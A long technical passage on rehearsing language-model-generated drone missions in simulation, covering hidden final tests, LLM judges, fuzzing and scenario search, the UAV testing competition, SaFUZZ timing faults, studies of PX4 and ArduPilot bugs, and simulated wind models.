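The operator should reserve a few scenarios for final testing and never send their results to the model. The model could repair its plan using simulations in still air with the mast at its surveyed position. The final test could then move the mast 1.5 m in each direction, roughly the average map error on the Michigan farm, and add a wind not used during repair. If the operator tells the model that its plan failed this test, the scenario is no longer hidden and needs to be replaced, since results from Ahmed and colleagues suggest that even a bare "fail" reveals too much.

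The final test also needs a different judge from the one used in the repair loop. If a second judge also passed 25% of bad plans, and its errors were unrelated to the first judge's, only about 6% would get past both. In the earlier example, the share of bad plans among those accepted would fall from half to a fifth. The errors of two language models are unlikely to be that independent.

It is better to check the plan with something other than a language model, such as code that calculates distances. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic judges, found that language models tend to accept too much, though not in every case. In one test on mathematics problems, a model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones. A single meaningless symbol could also fool some models, and larger models were not reliably safer. A repair loop checks repeated revisions, so a bad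 plan has many chances to pass because of a weakness like these.

An attempt limit of three or four is reasonable for a mission as simple as the mast inspection. If a current model still fails after that, the cause is probably a wrong map, an unclear request or an impossible condition, and a person should find out which. The operator should save every failed version along with the final one, because a plan that passed on its tenth attempt needs closer review than one that passed on its first.

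The loop must also stop safely at the limit, so it should return no plan if the last check fails. In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, the model writes one more program after the last failed check, and the loop returns that program without simulating it. Their text calls for human supervision at this point, but an automatic system that followed the algorithm literally could send an untested plan to the aircraft.

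Every check needs to be rerun after even a small repair. Raising the mast plan from 30 to 42 m above the launch point corrects the height above the ground, but it would exceed a 40 m ceiling that the old plan stayed under. An operator who repeated only the failed height check would miss the new violation.

Repairing a working program is also risky. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked two small models to keep looking for faults in short programs without any test results. In one set of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one change at a time. Each round broke a correct program about 29% of the time and repaired a faulty one about 6% of the time. Sometimes the model added and removed the same change indefinitely. Stronger models with simulator feedback should do much better, but once the mast plan has passed, the operator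 should ask the model for further improvements only if there is time to repeat the whole rehearsal.

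## Generating harder scenarios automatically

The repaired mast plan passes in still air with a full battery and good satellite reception. The operator now needs to know which conditions make it fail, but there are too many combinations to set up by hand. Software can choose them instead. One method, called fuzzing, generates many varied or unusual conditions to provoke failures.

### Why one clean run says little

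A simulated flight can pass once and fail the next time with the same settings. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, simulated about 5,000 PX4 flights past obstacles. The sensors, the route planner and the simulator all involve some randomness. This matters most in borderline cases, where the aircraft may take a different way round an obstacle each time. Small changes to the scenario can also affect the outcome. In four flights that differed only by a slight shift of one obstacle, two kept a safe distance, one came too close and one crashed.

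If a plan fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the operator needs 59 runs if the plan fails 5% of the time, and 299 if it fails 1% of the time.

Repeating a run helps only if something differs between the runs. PX4's built-in physics gives repeatable results, so 59 runs with identical settings may be no more informative than one. The operator has to vary the sensor noise or the conditions.

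### The cost of a grid

The most orderly approach is to list a few values for each condition and fly every combination. For the mast mission, the list could be:

| Condition | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wind direction | Every 45° | 8 |
| Wind speed | 3, 6, 9 and 12 m/s | 4 |
| Battery | Full, partly charged, old | 3 |
| Positioning fault | Lost signal, sudden jump, slow drift | 3 |
| Flight phase when the fault starts | Outbound, at the mast, return, landing | 4 |

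That makes 8 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,152 runs, which take 96 hours on one machine at 5 minutes each. Five minutes is realistic for a detailed simulator. *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* (Shrinah and Bennett, 2025) gives a figure of about 100 hours for 1,000 obstacle-avoidance flights, or 6 minutes each. Adding one more condition with three values would increase the run time of the mast grid to 12 days.

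The list leaves out still air because the eight wind directions would then be identical, wasting 252 runs. The operator can also reduce the number of runs by testing every pair of values at least once, such as each wind direction with each battery state, instead of every combination. This takes only 32 runs, or 2 hours 40 minutes, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a strong headwind and an old battery on the return leg.

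A grid can also miss failures that occur between the values it tests. For example, if the plan fails only when the wind comes from between 100° and 120°, a grid that tests 90° and 135° will miss it.

### Random sampling

Random sampling draws each value from its whole range, so it doesn't always skip the same values. If 5% of all possible conditions make the plan fail, 59 random runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure and take just under five hours.

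Random runs can also estimate how often the plan would fail, if the operator draws the conditions in realistic proportions, for instance from local wind records. The failure rate from a search for bad cases can't be used this way, because most of the runs test conditions already predicted to be bad.

Most random runs are uneventful. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, placed obstacles at random on a drone's route in 2,716 simulations. The drone came within 1.5 m of an obstacle in only 265 of them, about 10%, even though the generator favoured awkward layouts.

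### Searching towards failure

A search uses the result of each run to choose the next. It needs an oracle that gives a margin, such as the distance by which the aircraft stayed outside the 8 m limit at the mast. Suppose the margin is 1.1 m with a north wind, 0.5 m with a west wind and 0.3 m with a south-west wind. The search keeps the south-west wind, makes it slightly stronger or turns it a few degrees, and runs the mission again. It continues until the margin becomes negative or the time runs out. An oracle that reports only crashes would give the same result for all three winds, so the search would have no basis for choosing the next one.

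Methods differ in how they pick the next change. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a group of bad cases, then alters and combines them, as in *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning favours the kinds of choice that have worked before while still trying others. *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) describes a generator that places obstacles this way.

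Any of these can get stuck on one kind of failure and return dozens of versions of it. For the mast, the result could be fifty winds that all push the aircraft towards the same guy wire, and the operator may never learn that the battery runs out on the way home.

### The UAV testing competition

Researchers compare such methods at the *UAV Testing Competition*, which ICST, a software-testing conference, runs jointly with SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing. Entries test PX4-Avoidance, a module that uses a camera to steer a PX4 drone around obstacles. Each entry is a program that places up to three tall boxes in a 70 by 40 m area on the drone's route. The boxes may not overlap and must leave the drone a way through.

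A simulated flight earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 m of a box, 2 points if it comes within 1 m and 1 point if it comes within 1.5 m. The organisers fly each test three times and average the points. The score is then

10 × points / (boxes² × flight time in minutes).

A four-minute flight that comes within 0.25 m all three times scores 3.1 with two boxes but 1.4 with three. The formula gives higher scores to simple, quick tests, which are also easier for a developer to understand, and a separate score is higher for more varied tests.

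Five teams entered the competition in 2025 (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, 2025, *SBFT tool competition 2025*). The table shows the number of tests in which the drone came within 1.5 m of a box, out of at most 20 evaluated on each of three missions. Surrealist is the organisers' baseline. The 2026 ranking is based on scores that Shrinah and colleagues recalculated without their own tool.

| Year | Generator | Tests within 1.5 m | Place |
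|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pseudo-Random | 24 of 57 | 1 |
| 2025 | Evolv-1 | 20 of 60 | 2 |
| 2025 | TGen-UQ | 2 of 17 | 3 |
| 2025 | PALM | 40 of 60 | Joint 4 |
| 2025 | Surrealist | 15 of 38 | Joint 4 |
| 2025 | OptObstacles | 1 of 12 | 6 |
| 2026 | Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 1 |
| 2026 | TLQD | 21 of 60 | 2 |
| 2026 | Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 3 |

PALM produced the most close approaches in 2025 but shared fourth place, because its tests resembled each other and scored few points each.

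The 2025 winner relied more on knowledge of the planner than on search. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes a generator that exploits PX4-Avoidance's tendency to choose paths that point towards the goal. The generator lays one box across the route so that the drone goes round a particular end, and puts a second at a right angle to the first, close to where the drone turns back towards the goal. The drone has to fly an S-shaped path between them and often passes too close to a box. The mast operator can use knowledge in the same way, for instance by starting with winds that push the aircraft from a viewpoint towards the nearest guy wire.

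### Cheap stand-ins for the simulator

Shrinah and Eder also saved time by trying each layout in a much simpler simulator first. It ran the real route planner but replaced the flight controller and physics with a rule that moves the drone in straight steps at up to 3 m/s. Only layouts that looked dangerous there went to the full simulator. Shrinah and Eder describe the simple version as about ten times faster, but Shrinah and Bennett later gave figures of 1.5 hours instead of 100 for 1,000 flights, which is nearly 70 times faster.

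A neural network is faster still, taking about 65 seconds to make 1,000 predictions. Shrinah and colleagues trained one to predict the smallest distance between the drone and a box from ten numbers that describe two boxes. The network screened large batches of random layouts, and the full simulator then ran the most promising ones. About 42% of these flights came within 1.5 m of a box, compared with 10% for random layouts. Under the 2025 rules, 58 of the 60 evaluated tests came that close. Shrinah and colleagues tested the tool after the competitions, on missions that were already public, so it didn't face the same conditions as the entries.

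The network was less accurate on missions other than the one it was trained on, which had a single straight leg past the boxes. Its typical error was 0.5 m on layouts like those in its training data, 0.7 m on another mission that passes the boxes once, and about 1.4 m on missions that pass them two or three times. The last figure is nearly as large as the 1.5 m danger threshold. An error that large is acceptable for choosing which flights to simulate, since the full simulator checks them, but the network should never be used to decide that a flight is safe.

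The tool's tests also had varied obstacle layouts but rather similar flight paths. Under the 2026 rules, the tool ranked first of four for obstacle variety on all three missions, but third or fourth for flight-path variety. The operator should therefore judge the variety of a test set by the paths the aircraft flew.

Training a neural network to stand in for Gazebo is not worthwhile for one mast inspection. The 2,716 training flights would take about 270 hours at 6 minutes each, almost three times as long as the whole mast grid. The autopilot's built-in physics is a better substitute because it can run all the combinations quickly, while a short program calculates the distance from the track to the mast and wires. Only the cases with the smallest margins then need to be run in Gazebo.

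### Scenarios invented by language models

Grids and searches vary only the conditions that somebody listed. A language model can suggest overlooked conditions, such as a rigger's van parked on the landing spot.

Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, built AutoSimTest around this idea. It divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

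1. The scenario agent looks up similar cases among 205 real drone incidents and describes an environment, a mission and the properties to test. A person approves or corrects the description.
2. The environment agent turns it into simulator settings, such as wind and visibility.
3. The mission agent writes the mission file. Ordinary software checks both agents' files against fixed rules, such as a 400-foot height limit, and sends errors back.
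4. The analytics agent picks relevant measurements from the flight log, plots them and describes any problem it sees.

Duvvuru and colleagues used Phi-3, a small open model from 2024, to generate 25 scenarios for five uses, including search and rescue and parcel delivery. Two of the researchers judged all 25 relevant and useful, though they noted that many were variations on avoiding obstacles. All the mission and settings files passed the rule checks, but the checks for these 25 scenarios used file formats for hypothetical drone systems. The researchers describe flights only from a separate city-surveillance scenario, which ran on both PX4 and ArduPilot.

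The analytics agent recognised the failed sensor in all seven logs it received. None of the logs came from a healthy flight, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would report a fault that isn't there. The study also reports no previously unknown fault in either autopilot. It supports the claim that agents can save developers work, but provides little evidence on whether the agents' scenarios find more faults than a random sample would.

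The simulators also limited which scenarios could be tested. One scenario called for a drowning person drifting in a river, which AirSim could not simulate. If the simulator ignores such a detail, the flight can pass without being tested on it. For the mast, the operator should let the language model suggest conditions, confirm that the simulator can represent each one, and use a grid or a search to choose exact values.

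Language models can also guide an existing search. *SaFliTe* (Zhu, 2026) uses a language model to judge how promising each candidate test is, based on the system's state and a written description of the safety goals. Adding it to three generators from the 2024 competition increased the number of tests that caused safety violations by 234.5%, 33.3% and 17.8%. The wide spread suggests the benefit depends heavily on the generator.

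### SaFUZZ and the timing of commands

Some failures depend more on exactly when something happens than on the drone's surroundings. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, built SaFUZZ to find these failures. They tested it on their own search-and-rescue system, Drone Response. Its mission software runs on a second computer aboard the drone and sends commands to PX4. The mission software goes through stages such as take-off, flying to a waypoint and hovering. PX4 has its own flight modes, such as following commands from an outside program, landing, or position control, in which a pilot steers. Failures can begin when the mission stage and the flight mode are incompatible.

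Each SaFUZZ test specifies a flight mode, a mission stage, a delay and an event, such as a pilot taking over or the aircraft crossing a geofence. SaFUZZ waits until the simulated aircraft reaches the chosen stage and mode, then triggers the event after the delay, which is typically between 50 milliseconds and just over a second. It can also add wind, GPS noise and compass interference.

The oracle is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the flight. It first checks that the event happened in the intended stage and mode, and marks the test invalid if it didn't. It then checks whether the aircraft responded correctly. An aircraft that carries on with its mission after the pilot takes over has failed, so checking only that the mission was completed would give the wrong result. The tree took about six hours to build and another hour or two to correct.

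Chambers and colleagues ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours on one computer, about 45 an hour. At that rate, the mast grid would take 26 hours. Of the 11,160 tests, 77 (0.7%) failed. SaFUZZ grouped similar failures and ran more tests similar to examples from each group to find the cause.

One of these follow-ups shows how misleading a single run can be. It tested the kind of takeover that a safety pilot at the mast relies on. A pilot tried to take control during take-off, with 20 runs for each range of delays. The system ignored every attempt within the first second, 65% of attempts between one and five seconds, and none after five seconds. Take-off began in one PX4 mode and later switched to another, and the takeover worked only after the switch. A tester who tried it once, six seconds in, would have concluded that it worked.

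The tests produced 11 candidate faults. Seven concerned modes or stages in the drone system, and one was in PX4, which didn't switch off the motors after landing in a particular mode. The other three were false alarms, because PX4 can report its hover mode as position control and the decision tree treated this as an error.

The researchers used a version of Drone Response from January 2024 and compared their results with what its developers had found by July 2025. Despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights in those 18 months, the developers found only one of the seven mode or stage faults. The comparison relied on change records that mention a mode or stage and on the chief architect's memory, so it may have missed some repairs. It still suggests that routine testing rarely triggers these faults, which require a particular event at a particular moment.

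### Trying the faults on a real drone

Chambers and colleagues then tried six of the seven faults on a real six-rotor drone running the same software. They left out the GPS fault because they couldn't control satellite reception.

| Fault in simulation | Result in the field |
|---|---|
| Ignores a command to land while hovering | Recurred: began to land, then flew to the next waypoint |
| Ignores the pilot's takeover during take-off | Recurred |
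| Switches rapidly between landing and obeying the mission software | Recurred: nearly crashed before the pilot stepped in |
| Ignores a return command during take-off | Recurred |
| Ignores the pilot's takeover during a return that the geofence triggered | Did not recur |
| Ignores the pilot's takeover after a geofence warning | Did not recur |
| Switches between landing and take-off when GPS is noisy | Not flown |

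Four of the six problems recurred in the field, and the two that didn't both involved a geofence. Chambers and colleagues conclude that the simulated geofence was probably unrealistic. The real geofence also behaved inconsistently in the field and often reacted earlier than expected. But the rapid switching between modes, which also came from the geofence tests, did recur, so the simulator was right about at least some behavior near a geofence.

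Timing may also explain the field flights in which the fault did not appear. In simulation, software sent the takeover command after a precise delay. In the field, one person watched a screen and told the pilot when to flip the switch, which could easily add a second or more. If the fault appears only in a short window, the pilot may have missed that window. A few field flights without the fault are therefore weak evidence that the fault is an artifact of the simulator.

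### What to do about false alarms

Simulators can miss real problems, and these results show that they can also report problems that don't exist. The SaFUZZ false alarms came from the oracle in three cases and probably from the simulated geofence in two more. Automatic search can make this worse because it looks for extreme results, so it tends to find the conditions in which the simulator is least accurate. A repair loop may then change a good plan to suit the simulator's error, for instance by moving the path closer to a guy wire to avoid a simulated gust that the real hill would block.

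The operator should first replay the failure with the same settings, then check the log to see whether the oracle classified the failure correctly. If it did, the operator should try the same conditions in a different simulator. A failure that appears in both is probably real, unless both simulators use the same incorrect map or wind model. The operator should treat the plan as failed until the failure has a clear explanation, because wrongly dismissing it could lead to the loss of the aircraft, while grounding the drone unnecessarily causes a day's delay.

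### From hand-written software to generated missions

These methods have a much longer record on hand-written software than on missions from language models:

| Method | Software under test | Source of the missions |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement, search and stand-ins in the competition | PX4-Avoidance, hand-written | Competition organisers |
| SaFliTe | Drone control software, hand-written | Competition benchmark, for the three generators above |
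| AutoSimTest | Systems built on PX4 and ArduPilot, hand-written | Language model |
| SaFUZZ | Drone Response and PX4, hand-written | Researchers |

AutoSimTest comes closest, since a language model writes its missions, but those missions are meant to test the drone's software. If a flight goes badly, the developer looks for a fault in that software, whereas the mast operator wants to know whether the mission itself is at fault. So none of these results measures how well stress tests catch bad plans from a language model.

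The methods should need little change for a generated waypoint file, because the autopilot flies the file the same way whoever wrote it. A generated program is harder to test, since some of its code may run only in rare situations. For example, if the mast program retakes blurred photographs, at least some tests have to include a blurred photograph to run that code.

A model that issues commands during the flight is the hardest to test because it needs repeated runs at normal speed. The 1,152 mast runs would take 128 hours at 400 seconds each, and flying every combination ten times would take more than seven weeks.

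A reasonable programme for the mast waypoint file starts with the 32 runs that cover every pair of conditions, continues with a search of about 100 runs starting from those with the smallest margins, and ends with 59 random runs as the hidden final test. At 5 minutes each, these 191 runs take about 16 hours instead of 96. If all 59 random runs pass, the operator can be 95% confident that the plan fails in no more than about 5% of the simulated conditions those runs were drawn from.

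## Which software faults simulation reveals

All 191 of those runs take place in a simulator, so they can't reveal faults the simulator can't reproduce. The developers of PX4 and ArduPilot keep public records of bugs and repairs, which are the best guide to how common such faults are.

### 228 old ArduPilot bugs

Timperley and colleagues concluded that most real bugs are practical to reproduce in simulation, though they had expected otherwise. They started with about 29,000 changes made to ArduPilot's code before October 2017. A script cut these to 333 likely bug fixes, then two researchers read each one, and a third person settled disagreements. Of the 228 bugs that remained, 157 were in the code for copters, 50 in that for planes and 21 in that for ground vehicles. The researchers labelled each bug by what someone would need to trigger or observe it.

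| What the bug needs | Bugs | Share of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 | 4% |
| Several events at the same time | 13 | 6% |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind or an obstacle | 22 | 10% |
| A particular configuration | 81 | 36% |

A bug can appear in several rows of the table, and the study gives no total for bugs that need none of these conditions. The first three rows add up to 45, so at least 183 bugs (80%) need no hardware, simultaneous events or special surroundings. If bugs that need a particular configuration are also excluded, between 102 and 147 (45% to 64%) remain, and these should appear in a simple simulation with any ordinary settings.

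Some faults take only a few commands to trigger. Timperley and colleagues triggered two such faults in simulation. One kept a copter from arming again after an operator armed it twice and then disarmed it. The other made a copter on the ground start a motor when it received the parachute command.

Of the ten bugs that needed hardware, five were in code for a particular platform, four affected lights and sounds, and one appeared only on a board with little memory. Configuration is a bigger problem for the mast rehearsal. Of the 81 bugs, 61 depended on the firmware's compile-time options. Loading the aircraft's parameter file doesn't copy those options, so the operator should compare them separately.

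The 80% figure probably overstates how many bugs simulation can reveal. The study left out ArduPilot's shared libraries, which contain the sensor drivers and the state estimator. The researchers labelled many bugs from the code changes alone, without running the faulty version. The sample also included only fixed bugs, and bugs that nobody can reproduce are less likely to be fixed.

A test can also trigger a bug without detecting it. Only six of the 228 bugs were likely to crash the program, while 205 changed how the vehicle behaved. A test that checks only whether the software is still running would miss nearly all of them.

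### Later studies of PX4 and ArduPilot

SITL does not reveal faults in the drivers, the code that reads individual sensors and operates other parts. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that SITL runs nearly all of the real firmware but replaces the drivers with simulated ones.

*An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a PX4 bug that simulation can miss. PX4 converted the pressure reading from one barometer chip before the temperature reading, although the pressure calculation needs the temperature result. Nothing in the code looked wrong, and a developer found the mistake by reading the chip's data sheet. SITL would never run the faulty lines because a simulated barometer supplies a finished pressure value.

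Wang and colleagues collected 569 bugs from the two autopilots and classed 168 as specific to drones. About 29 of these (17.3%) were in hardware drivers. That is about 5% of all 569 bugs, close to the 4% in the ArduPilot study.

Simulation may reveal a smaller share of the dangerous bugs than of all bugs. Taylor and colleagues sorted 215 bugs that the developers of PX4 and ArduPilot had resolved between 2016 and 2019. Ordinary logic errors made up 68% of them, but nine out of ten of those had no obvious symptoms. Mishandled sensor failures made up only 20% of all the bugs but 40% of those that caused a crash. Of these sensor bugs, 47% could be reproduced with default settings, while the rest needed a particular environment or particular hardware. The true share that can be reproduced may be even lower, because the researchers discarded reports that were too vague to repeat.

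Timing makes sensor bugs harder to find. In one ArduPilot example, the aircraft was about to land, less than 2 m above the ground, when its motion sensors failed. The autopilot started a return flight using GPS alone. GPS is too imprecise for a climb so close to the ground, and the aircraft crashed. The same failure at normal height was harmless. With seven sensors that can each fail at any reading, there are more than 100,000 possible failures to test for every second of flight. Taylor and colleagues focused on the moments when the aircraft changes flight mode and found ten previously unknown bugs.

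In *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 read the code of PX4 and ArduPilot and proposed 428 possible flaws. The paper's system set aside 235 that involved parts such as cameras, gimbals or winches, because SITL can show that the autopilot accepted a camera command but not that the camera took a picture. The system tested the other 193 in simulation and reported 147 as likely flaws. Human experts rejected 40 of these and merged duplicates, leaving 105 confirmed flaws.

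The 235 are untested suggestions, and nobody knows how many are real, so they can't be compared directly with the ten hardware bugs in the ArduPilot study. They do suggest that the older study missed much of the code that controls attached equipment, because it left out the shared libraries. At the mast, that equipment includes the camera, which is the reason for the flight.

In one of the confirmed flaws, PX4 checks a mission against the no-fly areas when the operator uploads the mission, but doesn't reliably check it again if the operator adds another area afterwards. The operator should therefore upload the no-fly areas first and the mast mission last.

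### Why robot developers distrust simulators

Developers are reluctant to rely on simulation, even though it may be able to reproduce most known bugs. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of 82 robot developers, all of whom had used a simulator. About 85% had used one for testing, but 28 of the 82 had decided against simulation for at least one project. Fifteen of those 28 said it wasn't realistic enough, and the same number cited a lack of time or resources.

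Developers' complaints about realism mostly concern physical effects. One developer's vehicle model had no tyres, so it behaved wrongly in fast corners. Another found it hard to combine a simulated radio network with simulated terrain. These complaints don't contradict the bug studies, because a simulator that doesn't model tyres can still show that a vehicle fails to arm.

Others distrusted the simulator software itself. They reported crashes, timing problems and runs they couldn't repeat, which made it hard to tell whether a fix had worked. Of the 42 who had tried to automate their simulated tests, 33 had difficulties. The survey covers robots in general, and some of the software has improved in the seven years since. It also measures opinion, not how often simulators were wrong.

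There can be reason to distrust a failure in simulation as well as a pass. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a research workshop report, notes that some faults found in simulation are unlikely to occur in the field, and calls field testing the gold standard.

### From simulation to people to the field

Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024), in *HIFuzz*, describe a way to move from one kind of test to the other. In spring 2023, one of their drones crossed its geofence and climbed to 734 feet, well above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not set a reaction to the geofence and had left the throttle in the wrong position. The researchers, who later built SaFUZZ, designed three levels of tests for such mistakes:

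1. **Simulation only.** Software imitates the pilot and makes mistakes at different moments. After 700 runs, the researchers grouped similar results and chose 29 tests for the next level.
2. **A person with a simulated aircraft.** A pilot uses a real handheld controller, and a phone app gives the instruction for each action. Of the 29 tests, 19 showed a problem.
3. **A real aircraft.** A test reaches the field only after a safety review and any necessary repairs. The researchers had flown one such test, which confirmed that a repair worked.

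In three tests at the second level, pilots pressed the switch that should stop the motors. The aircraft landed in one test and flew back to its launch point in another. In the third, the pilot's commands conflicted with those of the mission software, and the aircraft crashed.

Field experience explained some of the mistakes. Pilots supervising several take-offs at once had to move each throttle to its neutral position, and under stress they often left it slightly off. The researchers changed the take-off software to remove this step. A simulated pilot could have revealed the effects of a misplaced throttle, but not why people misplace it. The study included only one field test, so it can't show how many extra faults the third level finds.

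The researchers' best argument for field testing is a fault in their own drone system. For several months, it occurred in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator. If the simulator had reproduced the fault at that rate, the chance of missing it in 30 simulated take-offs would have been (6/7)³⁰, or about 1%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. More runs would not have helped, because the simulation lacked something that caused the fault.

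The fault can also easily go unseen in a few real take-offs. Three in a row would all succeed 63% of the time. The operator would need 20 take-offs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and another 20 without a failure after a repair to be reasonably confident that the repair worked.

### What can cause a fault like this

Chambers and colleagues don't give the cause of their take-off fault, but they name race conditions as a type of fault that may occur only in the real world. In a race condition, two processes run at the same time and the result depends on which finishes first.

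Suppose a program for the mast mission sends the autopilot a command to change flight mode, then sends the take-off command 100 milliseconds later. On the operator's laptop, the mode change always takes 20 milliseconds, so every simulated take-off works. On the drone's slower and busier processor, it takes between 40 and 110 milliseconds. If every delay in that range is equally likely, the take-off command arrives before the mode change is complete in one attempt out of seven, and the autopilot rejects it.

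Hardware can produce the same pattern without a race condition. A connector may lose contact when the motors start to vibrate, or a sensor may start slowly on a cold morning. A dip in voltage as the motors speed up can restart another component. SITL includes none of these parts, so it can't reproduce these failures unless somebody suspects them and adds them by hand.

Simulation reveals some race conditions. Liang and colleagues found one in PX4 that can make a pause command fail. One part of the autopilot switches to hold mode while another still uses the old waypoint, so the aircraft keeps flying. An operator who paused the mast mission because of an unexpected wire would see "Hold" on the screen while the drone continued towards the wire. A test oracle that checked only the flight mode would pass this flight, so it should also check that the aircraft stops.

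To look for timing faults, the operator can use logs from real flights to measure the delay between each command and the autopilot's reply, then use the same range of delays in simulation. Logs are also the best place to start after a failure in the field. Wang and colleagues could tell how developers had located the fault for 35 drone-specific PX4 bugs. The developers had used flight logs for 21 of them and reproduced the bug for only three.

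### What to expect for a generated mission

The table applies this evidence to a mission generated by a language model and rehearsed in SITL with a 3D model of the site. "Reliably" applies only if the firmware, settings and site model are right and the test oracle checks for the fault. It is also partly an inference, because Astu et al. and Liang et al. counted the faults that simulation revealed, not those it missed. The two rows marked "judgement" are not based on direct measurements.

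| Fault | Example at the mast | Does simulation show it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid command | A waypoint with an impossible value | Reliably, if the flight reaches that command | Liang and colleagues confirmed 57 flaws in how autopilots handle command inputs |
| Wrong order | Flying to the mast before finishing the take-off | Reliably (judgement) | SITL carries out the commands in the order it receives them |
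| Wrong place or height | 30 m above the launch point instead of the ground | Reliably | Astu and colleagues saw ten of ten farm surveys start at the wrong edge |
| Missed area | No pass along the north side | Reliably | Astu and colleagues found height or spacing errors in ten of ten tower inspections |
| Collision with a mapped object | Hitting a guy wire in the site model | Reliably | In tests by Astu and colleagues, eight of ten deliveries hit a building |
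| Mode conflict | The autopilot ignores the safety pilot during take-off | Sometimes | Four of six SaFUZZ faults recurred when Chambers and colleagues flew a real drone |
| Timing fault | The take-off command arrives too early | Sometimes | SITL showed the PX4 pause fault but never the one-in-seven take-off fault |
| Hardware fault | The camera accepts a command but takes no picture | Not at all | Timperley and colleagues found ten bugs that needed hardware; Liang and colleagues set aside 235 possible flaws |
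| Unmapped obstacle | An antenna arm fitted after the survey | Not at all (judgement) | The arm isn't in the site model |

The mode and timing rows matter less when the plan is an uploaded waypoint file than when a program on a second computer commands the aircraft during flight, because the program's commands can arrive late or conflict with the autopilot's flight mode. For a job as simple as the mast inspection, a waypoint file avoids many of the faults that simulation shows only sometimes, although a safety pilot's takeover can still go wrong and needs its own test.

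## Wind and battery

A waypoint file with no software fault can still leave the drone without enough battery to get home. Wind changes how long the mission takes and how hard the motors work. Simulators usually model wind and battery crudely.

### How simulators represent wind

Most simulators start with still air. The simplest alternative is a constant wind, with the same speed and direction everywhere. PX4's north and east wind settings give the direction the wind blows toward, and the operator can change them during the flight. ArduPilot's setting gives the direction the wind comes from, so its example value of 180 means a wind from the south.

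The mast is north of the launch point. To simulate a 6 m/s headwind on the way out, the operator would set SIH_WIND_N to −6 in PX4, since a positive value would produce a tailwind. In ArduPilot, the operator would set SIM_WIND_DIR to 0 and SIM_WIND_SPD to about 8.5, to make up for the weaker simulated wind at 30 m.

More realistic models add random turbulence to the steady wind. The best known is the Dryden model. It starts with white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the last, and smooths it until the gusts rise and fade as they do in real air. last_letter's *Environment Parameters*, from the documentation of a fixed-wing simulator, describes this as shaping the noise to match the spectrum of real measurements. For gusts along the direction of flight, a simple version is:

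u_new = (1 − VΔt/L) × u_old + σ × √(2VΔt/L) × r

Here u is the gust speed, V is the speed of the air past the aircraft, and Δt is the time step. L is the typical length of a gust, σ is its typical strength, and r is a random number drawn at each step, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With V = 10 m/s, L = 150 m, σ = 1 m/s and Δt = 0.1 s, each step keeps 99.3% of the old gust speed and adds about 0.12 m/s times r, so a gust fades over roughly 15 seconds.

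L and σ should suit the site. *Towards Robust Optimization-Based Autonomous Dynamic Soaring with a Fixed-Wing UAV* (2025) estimated them from flight data by subtracting a smooth average wind from the measurements and fitting the Dryden model to the remainder. Its 300 simulation runs also varied the average wind by up to 25%.

Some simulators also let the operator script a gust. PX4's documentation describes settings for a gust's start time and duration in Gazebo Classic, and Parrot's *About simulated wind* describes gusts that follow a formula the operator writes. Scripted gusts are useful for testing a specific hazard, such as a gust from the south while the aircraft hovers just outside the southern guy wire.

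### Checking that the wind is on

Setting a wind speed doesn't guarantee that wind will affect the simulated aircraft. PX4 users disagree about whether wind works in the current Gazebo. In the forum thread *Wind Effects in Gazebo*, MM345 reported changing the wind and seeing no effect, and someone replied that the new simulator did not yet support wind. In another thread, *Unable to simulate wind via make px4_sitl gz_x500_windy*, a user reported that the drone hovered perfectly still in PX4's "windy" world. Someone replied that the wind does act on the aircraft but has to be strong to have a visible effect. The PX4 1.18 release notes list a new wind option for the built-in physics but none for Gazebo.

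An autopilot can hold its position by tilting the drone into the wind, so a lack of drift doesn't show whether the simulation includes wind. The operator should check the tilt instead. Suppose the 2 kg mast drone has a drag in newtons of 0.05 times the square of the airspeed. In a 10 m/s wind, the drag is 5 N and the weight is 19.6 N, so the drone should hover at an angle of about 14°. If the log shows it hovering level, the simulation is running without wind.

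The same test is worthwhile whenever one program flies the aircraft and another supplies the physics. One ArduPilot user asked in *Does AirSim support ArduPilot wind settings?* why changing the wind in ArduPilot did nothing in AirSim. Nobody answered, but the change probably had no effect because AirSim calculates the motion, and ArduPilot's wind settings belong to ArduPilot's own physics model.

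### What the wind models leave out

A constant wind setting gives the simulated aircraft the same wind behind a row of trees as on an open hilltop. If the operator enters the 4 m/s measured in a sheltered launch field and the wind on the hill is 7 m/s, the simulation will be too easy for most of the route. Adding Dryden turbulence doesn't fix this, because it produces gusts typical of open air. It doesn't model the eddies that form behind a building or the mast itself, which can hit the aircraft where it has least room.

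An operator can add some of this by hand, by raising the wind in PX4's built-in physics once the aircraft leaves the shelter of the trees, or by scaling the wind force differently in separate regions in Gazebo. But someone has to supply the numbers, from measurements or an airflow calculation.

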